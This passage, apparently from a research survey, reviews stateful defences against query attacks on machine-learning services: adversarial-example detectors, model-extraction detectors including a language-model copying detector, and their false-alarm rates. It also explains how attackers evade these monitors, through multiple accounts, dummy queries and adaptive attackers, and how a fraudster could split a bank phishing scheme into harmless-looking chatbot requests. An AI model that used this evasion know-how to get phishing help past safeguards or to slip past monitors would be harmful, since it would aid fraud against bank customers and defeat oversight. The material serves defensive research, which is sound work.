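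Hashing does not remove the risk completely, because the detector must still be able to match similar pictures. Anyone with access to the store and the secret salt could compute a particular picture's fingerprint and check whether a customer had sent something very similar.

A shared store helps privacy because the defender doesn't need to record who sent each picture, but it can leak information between customers. If Blacklight refuses a document the first time someone uploads it, that person learns that another customer has probably submitted the same document since the last reset. Query provenance analysis would reveal less, because it doesn't refuse anything until a graph has more than 15 queries.

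### Ordinary use that looks like an attack

Most of the low false positive rates in this field were measured on unrelated pictures. Rates are much higher when honest users send many similar pictures.

Li and colleagues tested this with YouTube Faces, a set of short face videos. They chose 100 videos at random, treated every frame as a query, and repeated the test ten times. *Mind the Gap* reports tests of GWAD on several kinds of image, including successive film frames and night-time aerial images of animals and people. The table shows the share of ordinary queries that each detector flagged.

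| Ordinary pictures | Blacklight | PIHA | Query provenance analysis | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube face videos | 31.68% | 23.66% | 0.23% | – |
| Successive film frames | 25.47% | 26.19% | – | 17.99% |
| Aerial night pictures | 16.92% | – | – | 1.29% |
| Street scenes from a car | 2.17% | 1.43% | – | 0% |

Blacklight and PIHA had similar rates on the two sets of video frames, which suggests that the sets are about equally difficult. Query provenance analysis therefore probably handles video much better than GWAD does.

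Camera noise may explain GWAD's problem with film. When nothing moves, each frame shows the same scene with fresh noise, so the frames resemble an attacker's noisy copies of one picture and produce the same cluster of angles near 120 degrees.

Li and colleagues attribute their low false alarm rate to the natural variation in videos, which splits the frames into many scattered groups. Their test may also have been too easy. With 100 videos in the history, many graphs would have been large, and the outlier test flags only graphs that stand out from the rest. A single security camera on a service that otherwise receives unrelated pictures would be a harder test.

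AdvQDet can raise false alarms when different objects look alike. Ali and colleagues measured how often a picture of one German traffic sign triggered an alarm by matching a picture of a different sign. With the similarity threshold at 0.90, the rate ranged from 16 per cent for stop signs to 100 per cent for signs with a speed limit of 20. At 0.95, it ranged from 0.5 per cent for stop signs to 73 per cent for signs with a limit of 80. The higher threshold is probably the fairer test, since AdvQDet's designers use it for low-resolution pictures.

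These mistakes matter more for AdvQDet than for a detector that rejects the query, because AdvQDet returns the answer it gave earlier for the matching picture. A car that sent a picture of an 80 speed limit sign could receive the label for a different limit.

### When attacks are rare

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Precision, the share of flagged queries that really belong to an attack, is

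$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of all queries that belong to attacks, $r$ is the share of attack queries that the detector flags, and $f$ is the false positive rate. For query provenance analysis, Li and colleagues report averages of 96 per cent for $r$ and 0.04 per cent for $f$, in tests where one query in 100 belonged to an attack. The last column uses the false positive rate from the face videos.

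| Attack queries | Precision, $f$ = 0.04% | Precision, $f$ = 0.23% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 96% | 81% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 71% | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 19% | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 0.4% |

If one query in 100,000 is part of an attack, a service with a million queries a day receives 10 attack queries a day and wrongly flags about 400 ordinary ones. Ten attack queries a day would add up to one Square attack of average length about every five weeks.

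Precision per query matters most if the system acts automatically, since each false alarm then affects a customer. If staff review the alarms first, they can look at whole graphs. If the 400 false alarms came from ten camera feeds, for example, staff would have ten cases to check and could exempt those cameras in future.

### What to do after an alarm

False positives matter more if the service bans accounts instead of refusing single queries, because a customer's chance of at least one false alarm grows with each query. At a false positive rate of 0.04 per cent per query, a customer who sends 1,000 unrelated queries has about a 33 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. At Chen and colleagues' setting of 0.1 per cent, the chance is 63 per cent. In practice, false alarms would probably be concentrated among fewer customers, because one user's pictures tend to resemble each other.

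| Response | What the attacker learns | Cost to an honest user after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the query | that this query was too similar | one missing answer |
| Ban the account at once | that the last query raised the alarm | loss of the account |
| Ban after a random delay | that some recent query raised the alarm | loss of the account, with no clear cause |
| Return an earlier answer | little, if the service gives only labels | a wrong answer if the pictures differ in class |
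| Return a false answer | nothing directly, but false answers may form a pattern | a wrong answer with no warning |

Chen and colleagues suggested the random delay to make it harder for attackers to tell when the detector had caught them. But the attacker keeps receiving answers during the delay. If the detector can first raise an alarm at the 51st query and the ban comes 50 queries later on average, each account provides about twice as many answers. SurFree would then need two accounts instead of three.

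False answers might prevent an attack like OARS from learning which queries pass. Feng and colleagues doubt that random labels or noisy scores would work for long, because an attacker could study the answers and identify the random ones. They also point out that an attacker who sends the same picture twice and gets a random label for the second copy has made the service misclassify an unchanged picture.

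Mistakenly refusing a customer's query is safer than giving a false answer. A customer who gets no answer can try again, complain or ask a person, but a customer who gets a wrong label may act on it.

### When both sides learn

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that a service can't stop HopSkipJump if it always gives the true label, because the attack will eventually find a small enough change, however well the classifier is trained. The service must sometimes withhold or alter its answer, and it needs a query history so that it can treat the same picture differently depending on whether it is part of an attack. But an attacker can learn to get round a fixed rule.

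They studied this contest in a framework called Adversarial Markov Games. Both sides use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error guided by rewards. The attacking program adjusts an attack's settings, such as its step size, and can also learn to disguise queries. The defending program uses a neural network to measure how far each new query is from the last known attack query. If the distance is within a threshold, it treats the query as suspicious and answers with the second most likely label. It adjusts only this threshold and does not use account information.

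Each CIFAR-10 test covered 100 targeted attacks with up to 5,000 queries each. An attack succeeded if it reduced the ℓ2 change to 3 or less. BAGS is a random-search attack that uses only labels.

| Attacker | Defender | HopSkipJump succeeded | BAGS succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | none | 100% | 5% |
| standard | fixed distance | 7% | 0% |
| learning | fixed distance | 85% | 93% |
| learning | trained, then fixed | 2% | 30% |
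| learning | learning, best run for the attacker | 23% | 5% |
| learning | learning, best run for the defender | 1% | 0% |

The fixed defence performed very well against standard attacks but failed against attackers that could learn. Learning attackers also got past Blacklight, with success rates of 78 per cent for HopSkipJump and 98 per cent for BAGS. Blacklight did not send refusals in this test, so hiding refusals is not enough to stop an attacker from adapting.

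The trained defender did less well against an attack it had not been trained against. HopSkipJump with OARS succeeded half the time against it, the same rate as against Blacklight. Retraining the defender against OARS cut that rate to 5 per cent.

The defender's false answers reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most about half a percentage point in the tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. This figure is weak evidence about customers who send similar pictures, because the ordinary queries were unrelated pictures with added noise. The tests were also unusually favourable to the defender because half of all queries came from a single attack. On a busy service, the last known attack query might be hours old or belong to a different attacker. The attacker had an advantage too, because the limit of 5,000 queries did not include those it used for training.

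### Defences that keep no history

Defences that make each answer less useful to an attacker, such as Gradient Confusion, also avoid the problems of memory and privacy. But it is difficult to make answers less useful to attackers without harming honest users.

Fu and colleagues change the scores but keep the label the same. Their Dashed Line Defense alters the margin, which is the top score's lead over the next one. An attacker tries to reduce this margin to zero. Over some ranges, an earlier defence made the reported margin rise as the real one fell, so that progress looked like failure. Fu and colleagues got past it by having the attacker reduce the reported margin until progress stopped, then increase it, and keep alternating. This cut the share of pictures the classifier still labelled correctly under attack from 61.7 to 41.5 per cent.

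The Dashed Line Defense divides the possible margins into intervals of width $\tau$. If $L$ is the true margin and $b$ is the start of its interval, the service reports one of two values:

$$b + h\tau + (1-h)(L-b) \qquad \text{or} \qquad b + h\tau - h(L-b)$$

Here $h$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. As the true margin falls, the first value falls and the second rises. The defence switches between them in narrow bands, so the attacker can't tell which one applies.

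For example, with $\tau = 8$, $h = 0.3$ and bands one tenth of an interval wide, an attack might produce these margins:

| True margin | Reported margin |
|---|---|
| 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 |

An attacker who keeps only changes that lower the reported margin would accept the move from 2.8 to 2.0 but then reject both 1.2 and 0.4, although each is closer to success. A larger change could still succeed, because the service reports the wrong label unaltered once the true margin falls below zero.

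In tests on ImageNet, the Dashed Line Defense held up better than earlier defences of its kind, even against attackers who adapted to it. It disadvantages customers who use the scores, for example to decide which pictures a person should check. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it also does not protect against label-only attacks.

*Counter-Samples* (2025) describes a defence that changes the input instead. For each query, the defender uses full access to the model to compute a version of the picture designed to hinder an attacker's search, and the model answers from that version. Across ten attacks, the attacks' average failure rate rose from 13 to 74.7 per cent on ImageNet and from 3.5 to 67.7 per cent on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one percentage point. The service has to do extra computation for every query, including those from honest users.

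These defences could also help a sequence-level detector. If misleading scores force Square to send hundreds of queries instead of 17, the detector has time to build a graph and raise an alarm. But the Dashed Line Defense would not slow SurFree, because SurFree uses only labels. With a daily reset, SurFree would need only about four days to fool a CIFAR-10 classifier.

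## The same idea against model copying and chatbot misuse

An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier usually sends many small variations on one picture, but one who wants to copy a model or get a chatbot's help with a crime may have no reason to send similar queries.

### Copying a model by altering pictures

In model copying, also called model extraction or model stealing, an attacker sends inputs to a service, records the answers, and trains a new model on them. The attacker doesn't have to label the data, and can also use the copy as the surrogate in a transfer attack.

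Early copying attacks left much the same trail as black-box attacks. The copier starts with a few real pictures and makes new ones from them. Hooda and colleagues give the rule for a common version:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(x_t, F(x_t))\big)$$

Here $F(x_t)$ is the service's answer to picture $x_t$, $L$ is the copy's loss on that picture, and $\eta$ is the step size. The copier can compute this gradient on its own copy without querying the service, but each new picture is still a fixed step from an earlier one.

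Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, look for this regularity. For each new picture, their detector finds the distance to the closest earlier picture from the same client with the same predicted label. They expect an honest client's distances to follow roughly a bell curve, while a copier's pile up at a few values set by the step size. The detector measures the fit to a bell curve with the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

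$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

The $d_{(i)}$ are the distances in increasing order, $\bar d$ is their mean, and the constants $a_i$ come from the spacing expected in a normally distributed sample. $W$ is close to 1 when the distances are normally distributed. Once it has more than 100 distances, the detector removes extreme values and raises an alarm if $W$ falls below a threshold. Like GWAD, it checks for a regular pattern, not only for closeness.

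On MNIST, PRADA caught two attacks of this kind after 120 and 130 queries, with no false alarms. The first 100 queries were real pictures, so each alarm came within 30 queries of the first altered picture. But the attacker had already gained a lot by then, since a copy trained on only the 100 real pictures scored 83 per cent for agreement with the original, compared with 98 per cent after 102,400 queries.

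PRADA had more trouble detecting attacks on traffic-sign models. It missed one attack at the lower thresholds because the attack used large steps whose distances happened to look normal. With a stricter threshold, PRADA caught the attack but raised many false alarms on sequences of 30 photographs taken while approaching a single sign, as a self-driving car might take them.

A copier can also send dummy queries that restore the bell curve of distances. Juuti and colleagues calculated that this would take three to ten extra queries for every useful one. They simulated only the distances, and their attempts to make real pictures with the right distances failed, so the true number may be higher. Spreading the queries over enough accounts would also work, because PRADA checks each client separately.

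SEAT, a more direct defense that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, counts similar pairs of pictures within each account and bans the account if there are too many. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes SEAT's feature extractor as a similarity encoder built with adversarial training. According to Hooda and colleagues, SEAT can force an attacker to use as many as 65 accounts to copy one model.

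### Copying with ordinary pictures

A copier doesn't have to alter the images it sends. In the Knockoff Nets attack, the copier downloads a large collection of unrelated photographs and sends each one once. Atli, Szyller and colleagues repeated the attack in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), using 100,000 ImageNet photographs against five classifiers. One classifier recognised 98.1 per cent of traffic signs and its copy recognised 94.8 per cent, although ImageNet has none of that classifier's classes. The weakest copy, of a classifier for eye disease, reached 53.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.1 per cent for the original.

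The first premise of the argument for query histories, that an attacker has to send related inputs, doesn't hold for model copying. Someone searching for an adversarial example has to compare the answers to such inputs, but someone copying a model learns something from almost any answer and learns more from varied inputs.

*FDINet* (2023) compares PRADA, SEAT and a new detector on batches of 500 queries. The ranges cover four image datasets, with two attacks each in the first and third rows.

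| Source of the copier's pictures | PRADA | SEAT | FDINet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering earlier pictures | 97–100% | 69–91% | 87–96% |
| Collecting photographs (Knockoff Nets) | 0–28% | 0–65% | 90–100% |
| Generating new pictures with a neural network | 1–34% | 75–90% | 100% |
| Honest batches flagged | 1–36% | 0–4% | 0% |

PRADA caught at most 28 per cent of Knockoff batches, on two of the datasets, and on one of these, CIFAR-10, it also flagged 36 per cent of honest batches. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, likewise found only a subtle difference between the PRADA scores of honest users and Knockoff copiers. PRADA did badly against generated pictures as well as natural photographs. It works when the copier makes new queries by altering old ones.

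FDINet measures how far each picture's features, taken from inside the protected model, lie from those of training pictures with the same label. A small classifier then classifies each picture, and the detector averages the results over the batch. FDINet still combines weak evidence from many queries, but the evidence is how unusual each query is, not how it compares with other queries.

The high detection rates partly reflect how the test was set up. FDINet's classifier has to be trained on examples of unusual pictures, and on three of the four datasets these came from the same collections that the Knockoff copier used, though they were not the same pictures. On the fourth, a set of celebrity faces, the collections were different, and FDINet caught 93 per cent of Knockoff batches. That figure is the best guide to how well it would detect an unfamiliar copier.

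Other detectors compare a whole account with normal data. Mei and colleagues keep a window of each account's latest queries, group them by predicted class, and compare the average and spread of each group's features with those of the training data. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, track the distribution of each user's queries and report detecting even copiers who knew about the detector.

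A defender may not need the query history if a copier's pictures are unusual enough. Atli and colleagues trained a filter that judges each picture on its own, so an attacker can't evade it by opening new accounts. For four of their five classifiers, it caught 93 to 99 per cent of the copier's ImageNet pictures and wrongly flagged 1 to 7 per cent of honest ones. It failed for the fifth, which recognises everyday objects, many of which also appear in ImageNet. There it caught 63 per cent of the copier's pictures and wrongly flagged 44 per cent of honest ones.

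Adding up the filter's results might not solve the problem of false alarms, because an honest customer with unusual pictures would probably trigger the filter repeatedly, like the shoe shop in the earlier example. With a detection rate of 93 per cent and a false positive rate of 7 per cent, Wald's test would need only four or five queries to reach the limit used earlier, but this assumes that the queries are independent.

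A copier whose pictures resemble the training data poses a more basic problem. Atli and colleagues call such a copier "virtually undetectable". If the copier's queries follow the same distribution as honest ones, each query adds no evidence on average, so a longer history doesn't help.

Researchers disagree about whether this copier is realistic. Mei and colleagues assume that copiers have little data like the training set, because anyone with enough of it could train a comparable model without stealing one. Atli and colleagues reply, in effect, that unlabelled pictures of almost anything are easy to find. The reply is more convincing for services whose labels are expensive. For example, someone with thousands of unlabelled medical scans still lacks the diagnoses, which the service supplies.

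### Copying language models

A copier of a language model sends prompts and trains on the replies. The prompts can come from encyclopedia articles, exam questions or templates, and each may look like a normal request. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, therefore judge a window of 1,500 queries at once. They turn each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compare the window with past ordinary traffic, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

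$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

Here $k$ is a similarity between 0 and 1, the $x$'s are queries in the window, the $y$'s are ordinary queries, and a bar means an average over pairs. If the average similarity is 0.6 within the window, 0.5 within ordinary traffic and 0.4 between the two, the result is $0.6 + 0.5 - 0.8 = 0.3$. The result is close to zero when both sets come from the same distribution.

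Liu and colleagues tested 14 pairings of copying prompts with ordinary text. They also adapted PRADA and SEAT to work on the same windows. The table shows how often each detector flagged a window, depending on the share of the window's queries that came from a copier.

| Detector | No copier | 5% | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
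| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Detection drops quickly at low shares because the expected MMD² is proportional to the square of the copier's share. At 5 per cent, the 0.3 in the example shrinks to 0.00075. Random variation is roughly inversely proportional to the window size, so a defender needs a window about four times as large each time the copier's share halves. On five of the pairings, increasing the window from 100 to 1,500 queries raised detection at a 5 per cent share from 1.2 to 74.4 per cent.

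The image detectors did far worse in their original form. PRADA flagged 51.6 per cent of ordinary users and 49.0 per cent of copiers, which is no better than chance. SEAT flagged 14.3 per cent of ordinary users and 15.0 per cent of copiers. One reason is that a copier's prompts can be either more or less alike than an honest user's. When Liu and colleagues let the adapted SEAT flag unusually low scores as well as high ones, its average detection rate rose from 33.9 to 78.2 per cent, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 7 to 13 per cent.

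The 0.3 per cent false positive rate comes from an easy test. The ordinary windows were random samples from the same pool as the reference traffic, so none of them represented a new customer with an unusual subject. In many pairings, the ordinary queries were texts such as film reviews or news, while the copier's came from Wikipedia. MMD can distinguish such texts, but a law firm that started sending contracts to the same service would also change the distribution of queries.

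The method also depends on clean reference traffic. When Liu and colleagues mixed 5 per cent of copying prompts into the reference, the detector flagged 62.7 per cent of honest windows and only 0.3 per cent of windows in which 5 per cent of the traffic came from a copier. Some copying had become part of the detector's baseline, so honest traffic deviated from it. A copier who started before the defender collected the reference could contaminate it in this way by accident.

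When Liu and colleagues used prompts closer to ordinary traffic to copy a model that judges whether film reviews are positive, the attack was harder to detect but produced a less accurate copy. The copy's accuracy fell from 76 to 67 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. Detection fell from 84 to 70 per cent when attack prompts made up 5 per cent of a window, but the detector still caught every window when they made up 10 per cent or more. The team tested only two such variants on one task and warn that a stronger attacker could do better.

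An alarm over mixed traffic also leaves the defender with more work, because it does not show which accounts to investigate. If a copier sent 10 per cent of the queries in a flagged window of 1,500, the other 1,350 are honest.

### Splitting a harmful task into harmless requests

Decomposition means splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Suppose a fraudster wants to steal passwords from a bank's customers. A chatbot would probably refuse to plan the fraud, but it might write an email about a security update, design a login form, write code that saves what people enter, and explain how to send email to a long list, all of which a web designer could ask for.

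The requests share a purpose but few words, so a detector based on similarity cannot link them. There are also only four of them, far too few to shift the distribution of a window of 1,500.

Adding up a risk score for each request may not work either. If each request is 1.2 times as likely to come from a fraudster as from an honest user, four requests together give a likelihood ratio of only about 2, while the earlier example of Wald's test required 10,000. *SafeDream*, which adds up risk scores over a conversation, depends on at least some turns scoring higher than harmless ones.

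Requests may be suspicious only in combination. Few honest people need all three of a login form that imitates a bank's, code to store the passwords and a mass email to the bank's customers, unless they work for the bank or test its security. A monitor that reads the requests together could notice this even if each one scores zero. This differs from adding up weak signals, because each request alone may give no signal.

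Reading the turns together takes more computation. Over a 20-turn conversation, a monitor that rereads everything after every turn processes 210 turns' worth of text, compared with 20 if it reads each turn once. Checking after every fifth turn would reduce the 210 to 50, but the chatbot could answer up to four more requests before the next check.

The fraudster can also start a new conversation for each request, use several accounts, or send one part to another company's chatbot. In the last case, no single company has the full sequence. A monitor that covers a whole account would still catch someone who only starts new conversations, but it would have to pick four relevant requests out of months of unrelated ones.

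Some chatbot misuse is easier to link. Nayan and colleagues used a graph to link malicious prompts that all try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, and the wording of such prompts tends to reflect that shared goal. Their success suggests that repeated attempts at one goal can be linked, but it is poor evidence about a task split into different-looking parts.

### What links the queries

| Attack | Link between queries | Honest users who look similar | Weakest premise |
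|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling an image classifier | small changes to one picture | fixed cameras | the features recognise related pictures |
| Copying by altering pictures | regular steps from earlier pictures | cars approaching a sign | the copier has to alter earlier queries |
| Copying with collected pictures or text | unusual subject matter | new customers in a different field | honest queries look different |
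| Splitting a harmful task | a common purpose | web designers, security testers | the defender can bring the parts together |

The link between queries depends more on how the attacker chooses the next query than on what the attacker wants. In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) studied attackers who use someone else's classifier for a different job, such as sorting medical pictures with a model trained on everyday objects. The attacker surrounds each medical picture with a frame. Designing this frame through queries alone requires estimating gradients, which takes many similar pictures, so the 2019 detector with its 50 neighbours worked well.

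A detector built for one kind of link between queries can be useless against attacks that form another kind. Query provenance analysis would probably miss a Knockoff copier, because 100,000 unrelated photographs would form few links above its floor. A window of 1,500 queries would hide a Square attack of 17, which would make up only about 1 per cent of it. A service that faces both threats would need both kinds of detector.
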